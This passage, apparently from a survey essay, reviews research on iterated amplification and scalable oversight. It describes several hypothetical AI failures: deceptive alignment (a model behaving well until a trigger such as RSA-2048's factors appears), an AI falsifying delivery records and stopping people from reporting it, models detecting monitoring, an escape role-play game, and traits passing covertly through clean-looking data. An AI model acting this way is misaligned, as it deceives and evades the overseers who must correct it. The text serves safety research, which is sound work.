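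In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose new rules to deal with this. One player, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one simple enough for a human to judge.

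Suppose a false claim rests on 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which one. The estimator can give each subclaim a 1% chance of being false and still rate the whole claim as certainly false. The prover will almost always pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so it earns very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep the prover's average earnings low in this way with not much more computing power than the prover has.

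An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. The drug would lose its majority only if a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are.

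The proven savings are large only when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. In a chain of reasoning where all $q$ subclaims have to hold, doubts of size $\varepsilon$ about each can add up to $q\varepsilon$, so $\rho = q$ and the advantage disappears. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on broad evidence much better than it suits long deductions such as the permutation task. It rejects correct arguments that are too sensitive to small doubts, which is safer than accepting incorrect ones but makes the protocol less useful.

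The bound on the estimator's work also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$. This is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a practical version would have to do much better than the proof guarantees. Three of the six researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The result is a mathematical proof about idealised players, and it is not yet known whether training produces players who behave like them.

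### Several steps of supervision

In the induction, each model must be good enough to judge a somewhat stronger successor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how well language models supervise stronger ones in four games. In each game, one model tries to misbehave and a supervising model tries to stop it. The games were a social game with a hidden opponent, a debate with a model as judge, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from the company that built it.

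They rated the models on a chess-style scale, with separate ratings for general ability and for each role in each game. If the supervisor's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the supervisor wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

In the debate and the role-play, more capable models were better supervisors but not better opponents. In the code game, opponents gained more from general ability than supervisors did, mostly because stronger models more often produced altered programs that still worked. They were no better at hiding the flaw once they had a working program.

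Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which would become the trusted supervisor of the next. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. For example, suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first supervisor, a point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, and the game gives the supervisor a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Their formula then gives the following results:

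| Number of steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, balancing the size of each jump against the number of rounds. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the game favours neither side. A long chain therefore helps only if supervising is easier than evading supervision when both sides are equally capable.

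The estimated chance of success against an opponent 400 points more capable than the first supervisor, with the best number of steps, is 51.7% for the debate, 13.5% for the social game, 10.0% for the code and 9.4% for the role-play. The debate figure is the least impressive, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. In all four games, the chance falls further for stronger opponents.

These estimates don't give the odds that iterated amplification would work. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the odds for chains of steps from fitted lines, assuming that the steps don't affect each other. They told the opponents to misbehave instead of training them to, and they didn't train a successor after any step. The supervisor usually worked without copies of itself to help, so amplification might improve the odds. The researchers could tell who had won from the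 rules of the game or the correct answers, except in the role-play, where another language model decided.

### Language models that help to train other models

Some recent training methods use the vocabulary of iterated amplification for something different. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline for a model that operates software. A larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek works through simulated computer tasks, and the smaller model learns from about five million of the resulting examples. In a second stage, the smaller model sees a question $x$, a failed answer and a critique of that answer, and learns to produce the corrected version by minimising

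$$-\sum \log P_\theta(y_{\text{corrected}} \mid x, y_{\text{failed}}, \text{critique}).$$

This is mainly distillation, because the teacher is a separate model that was stronger from the start, not an amplified version of the student. Learning from such a teacher can bring a small model closer to the best existing model, but it can't show how to surpass that model. A computer can automatically check for many of the errors the student learns to avoid, such as sending text where a program expects a number.

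Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) tested whether Claude models can do alignment research themselves. The agents worked on a problem in scalable oversight: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is a distillation problem in which the student is more capable than its teacher, and the teacher has no copies of itself to help.

Researchers score such methods by how much of a performance gap they recover. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings it to 70% has recovered half the gap. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five. In this example, those scores would mean 64.6% and 79.4%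 of answers right. Calculating the score requires correct answers, so the researchers had an outside check that they wouldn't have on a task beyond human judgment.

In a second study, in August 2026, Anthropic asked whether the agents could find training methods that reduce known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Anthropic, the agents found methods for all ten failures it tried, without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on withheld tests and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

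For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model had started at 60%, the agents would have raised its score to 94% and the researchers to 68%. The methods still worked on larger models, which were up to 4.7 times as large according to Anthropic's announcement, or 4.5 times according to the technical version.

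The August study is the closest of these to the plan of having each model help align the next. But the agents improved their methods by repeatedly testing them against benchmarks, which gave them an external score that iterated amplification is supposed to do without. The withheld tests make it less likely that the methods merely exploited the benchmarks, but they can detect only failures that somebody already knew how to measure. A larger model's work also isn't necessarily beyond people's ability to judge.

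## Can the scheme be safe without looking inside the trained model?

Researchers judge iterated amplification mainly by whether the trained model's answers match the amplified system's. But two models can give the same answers in training and pursue different goals later, so even a perfect match isn't enough to tell what the model has learned.

Hubinger separates outer alignment from inner alignment. A training objective is outer aligned if people would like a model that optimized for it. Inner alignment is about whether training produces such a model. In the imitative version of the loop, the objective leads towards HCH, so outer alignment depends on how the people in that tree behave. Even if those people were wise and careful, inner alignment wouldn't be guaranteed, because X is a neural network that has learned to reproduce their answers.

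### Same answers, different goals

Suppose two versions of X answer every training question as the amplified system would. One predicts the overseer's answer and gives it. The other has a goal of its own, such as gaining control of as many computers as possible. It predicts that training will change it if it answers badly, so it gives the expected answers until it detects a sign that training is over. Hubinger calls the second case deceptive alignment.

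The sign could be one that no tester can produce. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that developers can't test how an AI would behave after someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor. A model that waited for those factors before misbehaving would pass every test people can give it today.

On AXRP, Christiano describes a more ordinary way the same problem could arise. An AI runs a warehouse, and its training rewards it when the records show prompt deliveries. It falsifies the records, and people notice and add the episode to the training data as an example of bad behaviour. The AI could learn not to falsify records, or it could learn to stop people from reporting the next falsification, since both lessons fit the data. Christiano also considers an AI with some arbitrary goal that behaves well only so that training preserves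 that goal, but he calls this far more speculative.

Ordinary testing is also weak against rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. A million tests without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly three in a million. Christiano worries about a system that turns against people once in a quadrillion decisions. Testing is even weaker against a deceptive model, because it avoids failing on anything that looks like a test.

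How much inner alignment matters depends on the stakes. Christiano thinks that if no single decision can do great harm, developers can keep retraining the model on its mistakes, and a good training signal is enough. Inner alignment becomes critical when one bad decision can't be undone. Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty in controlling an AI's motivations is that developers have to infer from safe situations how it will act in dangerous ones, and they can't start again if they are wrong.

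### Searching for the bad input

Christiano's simplest defence is adversarial training, in which a person or another AI searches for inputs on which X behaves badly. Nobody carries out X's proposals, but the overseer has to recognise a catastrophic one so that training can discourage it.

He doesn't think this is enough, because a dangerous input can exist but be very hard to find. He would therefore let the adversary change the activity of X's neurons directly. An adversary that can't factor RSA-2048 might still be able to switch on the neurons that would respond to the factors, and see what X does.

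The drawback is that the adversary no longer knows what situation X is responding to, and almost any action is reasonable in some situation. The overseer can see that something is wrong if X sends a particular message after reading an advertisement for help with a robot rebellion. But the overseer may not be able to tell whether the same message was a bad choice if X sent it because somebody altered its neurons.

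Interpretability tools, which help people understand a network's internal computation, would make the search easier. If they showed that X detects whether it is being monitored, the adversary could look for cases where X detects no monitoring. Formal verification is the extreme case, in which developers specify how far the adversary may alter the network's activity, then try to prove that no permitted change leads to a catastrophic action. Of these methods, only the search over inputs treats X as a black box.

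### Amplification with regular inspections

Hubinger's proposal, "imitative amplification + intermittent oversight", adds inspections to training. Whenever developers update the copy that helps the overseer, the overseer and the earlier copies examine X with interpretability tools and adversarial inputs. If they find deception, the developers can fix the problem or try another approach. Training otherwise works as before.

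It is important to catch deception early because a model that has become deceptive may start hiding the evidence. Hubinger thinks it might be too hard to spot deceptive thoughts in time, so he suggests checking that the model is myopic, a simpler property that rules them out. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to what HCH would say, and ignores its later consequences, so it has no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later.

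Myopia could also make the answers more useful, because it removes an incentive to give simpler, less helpful ones. A model that optimizes for the later effects of its answers might give such answers to make the person who reads them easier to predict in the next round.

In these inspections, the overseer has the advantage of always being at least as strong as the system X learned to imitate. But X can become stronger than that system by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and Hubinger says it must do this for training to be practical. Even an overseer stronger than X could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Whether hiding or finding is easier depends largely on the inspection tools, which the proposal doesn't supply.

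The inspection could also fail every model. If ordinary training produces networks that the tools can't read, the developers never get permission to continue. Hubinger's second variant, relaxed adversarial training, therefore trains X to pass. X learns to imitate the amplified system and, at the same time, to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe:

$$\text{loss} = \text{imitation error} + \lambda \times \text{estimated chance of catastrophe},$$

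where $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate counts. This discourages deception from the start, so nobody has to detect it afterwards. But X might lower the estimate by becoming harder to read. Hubinger thinks the risk may be greater when X learns from approval, because that version already rewards X for fooling the human.

### The case that imitation is safe anyway

Inspection would matter much less if systems trained to imitate humans were safe by nature. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject arguments that an advanced system of this kind would threaten humanity's survival. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that gained such control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human, so training a system to behave more like a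 human should make this outcome less likely.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. Five of them, with the replies, are as follows:

| Argument | How the imitator becomes dangerous | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director (Yudkowsky) | A part that decides what to think about seeks power in order to predict better | That part has only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to think its choices reach the outside world |
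| Cartesian demon (Christiano) | The imitator suspects that distant beings are broadcasting its data, and copies the harmful "mistakes" they insert | The same explanation without the beings is simpler |
| Simplicity of optimality (David Krueger) | "Do this as well as possible" is simpler to learn than "do this as a human would" | Nobody in the data takes over the world to finish a task, so the two are easy to tell apart |
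| Character destiny (Gwern Branwen) | The imitator continues a story about an AI that takes over | A human author can't write a plan that would work in reality |
| Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky) | Imitating human planning requires a planner, which then makes plans of its own | Working out a plan doesn't carry it out |

The sixth argument is deceptive alignment, and Cohen and Hutter have two replies. One is that the hidden agent would behave well in training only if it believed that it would still exist after the next update and could then affect the world. Training doesn't require this belief, because the agent could do its job equally well if it believed the world ended with each computation.

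Their other reply is that each gradient descent update is likely to weaken any scheming. A deceptive imitator needs one part that works out what a human would do and another that decides whether to pass the answer on. During training, the second part always passes it on. A component that did so automatically would perform just as well, so nothing in the training preserves the scheming. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music. If its developers stop training it on music, its ability to identify music fades as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, since it depends partly on the network's design.

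The observation about human history is weaker than it looks because no human has ever been able to take control of everyone else, so history doesn't show what people would do with that ability. The observation also applies less well to iterated amplification than to ordinary imitation, because X learns to imitate a person with many helpers, who is supposed to do things that no human can do alone. After several rounds, both successful and dangerous models would be "easily distinguishable from a human". The reply about gradient descent applies better to iterated amplification because it doesn't depend on whom the model imitates.

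Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning, and they think long-term planning agents pose a serious risk. Their argument therefore gives little reason to think the approval-based version of the loop is safe. It also doesn't cover today's leading language models. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as reinforcement learning agents that are penalised for behaving differently from a base model, which only predicts. It argues that this penalty doesn't reliably keep an agent's behaviour acceptable.

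### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An overseer might hope to prevent bad goals by reading the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which shows that clean-looking data can still carry a trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
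2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says it is the cat.

A short calculation shows why this can happen when both models start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\delta$, so its parameters are $\theta_0 + \delta$. If $J$ describes how the outputs on some unrelated question respond to the parameters, the teacher's outputs there differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by $\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Then

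$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move towards or away from it, whatever the question was about. The calculation holds only for small changes, but it explains why a shared starting point helps.

Researchers disagree about whether it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student can trace a pattern in the numbers back to the teacher's trait only if the two networks share the internal structures that link them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without it. They trained many students on number lists and compared each student's preference for the target animal with that of control students. For a family of small language models called Pythia, the results were:

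| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start is therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer without it is usually small.

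Transfer also depends on how developers train the student. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to them. Transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also varied with context. In one test, the student's training prompts included the standard instruction for Qwen, a Chinese language model. The student later mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies with that instruction and 12.9% without it, which was close to the original model's 8.9%. They conclude that the effect is fragile. LoRA isn't essential, however, since Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

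The signal can be quite simple. Tang and colleagues took the frequencies of the numbers that the teacher wrote first and drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These artificial lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in the Pythia model family, but only 5–36% in the OLMo family. Other work reviewed in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) traces the effect to rare points in the text where teachers with different traits would write different things. Masking these points mostly removes the effect.

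Iterated amplification comes close to the condition that most favours the transfer of traits, because the usual design trains one model continuously on answers that earlier versions of it helped to produce. In the 2018 experiments, the second model, H′, also wrote the final answers in X's training data, so the answers reached X without passing through an overseer. If an early version of X had a bad trait, its successors might acquire it from transcripts that looked fine to an overseer. Starting each successor from different weights would probably weaken the effect, but it would make training more expensive. The same mechanism could pass on good traits.

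This is still an extrapolation. The main experiments passed on a liking for an animal, which is much simpler than a hidden plan to deceive people, and they did so in a single step, with no overseer combining the answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired only the concept of owls, not the teacher's love for them.

### Knowledge that the tree can't reach

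Christiano came to think that iterated amplification also has an outer alignment problem, and that people would need to look inside the model to solve it. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between inventing an alignment method and inventing a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. He rejects a method if he can find such a story, even an unlikely one. He put the chance of finding a method that survives this test at 25–50%.

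In the story for iterated amplification, an AI learns how the world works from a huge number of videos. Gradient descent searches through many possible models of physics and finds a good one. That model can predict what a camera will show and what is happening off screen, such as which program a computer is running. The search was far too large to split into questions for copies of X, so the overseer cannot repeat it or check the result. People who refuse to use the model fall behind developers who use it. But if they use it to choose plans, they may end up with one in which computers off screen take over the cameras and show people pleasant but false footage.

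On AXRP, Christiano uses the height of the Eiffel Tower to explain the problem. Someone has to measure the height or look it up, because splitting the question into easier ones won't reveal it. A trained network may have learned the height from its training data, and it can learn many less obvious facts the same way, which a tree of people who only reason together can't recover.

His next idea, imitative generalisation, is to have gradient descent write a reference manual for the people in the tree. If $z$ is the manual and each $(x_i, y_i)$ is a question from the data with its answer, the search looks for the $z$ that maximises

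$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

The left-hand term measures how plausible people find the manual, and the sum measures how well it helps them predict the data. The overseers would then have the facts that would otherwise remain inside the network.

Christiano soon found a failure story for this method as well. A billion-parameter network may contain knowledge that won't fit into a readable manual. It might also predict the videos by simulating atoms. A manual that listed the atoms would let people predict the videos but wouldn't identify which atoms make up a person. Adding that information would make the manual longer and less plausible without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out.

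This leads to the problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has learned, including things that people can't check. A translator trained on cases that people can label could learn either of two rules that fit the labels equally well. For example, it could report whether there is a cat in the room, or it could predict whether a person would say there is one. The two rules give different answers only when the person is wrong, which is when people need the correct answer.

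Christiano considered preferring translators that are simple or fast, and checking that their answers fit together. For example, a translator that reports barking should usually also report a dog. He didn't think any of this was enough, because a translator that predicts human opinions could pass the same checks. He then asked why a translator passes them. If a single weight in the network links barking to dogs, that explanation is much simpler than an elaborate correlation that happens to give the same result. Researchers have to look at the network's structure to tell these explanations apart.

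### Estimating behaviour from structure

ARC's current work starts from the more basic problem of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights without running it on examples. According to an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity, such "mechanistic" estimates never rely on the assumption that a model's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. For instance, if a model makes few mistakes on 100 random inputs, researchers making a mechanistic estimate don't conclude from this that it makes few mistakes in general.

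The researcher illustrates the difference with numbers below $2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Ordinary sampling divides the total of 40 by 1,000 and estimates the average as 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another, so the unchecked numbers contribute nothing. It divides 40 by $2^{30}$ and gets about 0.00000004. If the assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason, which researchers can add to the estimate.

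ARC hopes that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. It calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. Its researchers already have a method for simple layered networks that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. The method tracks the distribution of the network's activity from layer to layer, using summaries such as the mean and variance.

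Training builds structure into a network's weights, which makes a trained network much harder to understand than a random one. This is one reason ARC wants to watch the network during training. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the finished code except how it behaves. If a network's weights could hide their structure this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the structure form might still understand it. If ARC is right, the inspections Hubinger proposes between rounds might come too late.

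ARC would still learn about users' questions by sampling them, because nothing has shaped those questions to look good to people or to fool them. Gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them.

The programme is far from producing a usable tool. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. ARC also hopes to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when a room looks safe on camera because somebody has tampered with the camera. Detecting this would help with both deception and latent knowledge, but nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

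ARC also needs to define good behaviour with a function that scores a model's outputs. This function does not have to be fast or practical. ARC's researchers have spent little time on this definition lately. A tree of people like HCH nearly fits these requirements, so iterated amplification could perhaps provide the scores, and ARC's methods could be used to check the model trained on them.

### How much of the black box remains

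None of these inspections requires a general theory of agents. A developer can ask how often one particular set of weights will cause a catastrophe on a particular range of inputs, and the answer might be a long list of facts that apply to no other network. Researchers in agent foundations, by contrast, look for results about agents of every kind.

Christiano defines optimisation without defining an agent. Suppose a computer outputs a single bit, and you don't know whether a 0 or a 1 is more likely to lead to human extinction. The bit is optimised for extinction, from your point of view, if learning that it is a 1 makes you think that 1 is the more dangerous choice. This definition depends on what the observer knows, so two people can disagree about the same bit and both be right. Developers would need a more definite criterion to test a network.

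Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour alone can go further than many people expect. People trust one another with very little knowledge of what happens inside a brain. Researchers can test an AI on vastly more situations than any person faces, at computer speed, and see how each change in training affects its behaviour. But this evidence is only as good as the inference from behaviour in safe situations to behaviour in dangerous ones, and a deceptive model would try to corrupt the evidence. Carlsmith expects the most promising approaches to combine behavioural tests with tools that partly reveal how the AI thinks.

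One of his suggestions is to build a transparent system out of parts that remain black boxes. The amplified system in IDA fits this description because its transcripts are readable, but distillation loses this transparency. A developer could skip the last distillation and use the amplified system itself. This would keep the transcripts, but every answer would take more time and computation. The copies inside the system would still need to be trustworthy.

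Without inspection, the scheme is safe only if gradient descent favours honest imitators, as Cohen and Hutter expect, or if the model's decisions stay small enough for people to correct. Inspection makes the scheme less dependent on these conditions. The human can remain a black box, but the learning algorithm has to predict well and also produce networks that the inspection tools can read. ARC's plan would also have developers follow the algorithm's work throughout training. The overseer needs to know whether X is deceiving people but can leave most of X's methods unexplained. Finding latent knowledge requires more inspection, because the facts that people need could be anywhere in the network.
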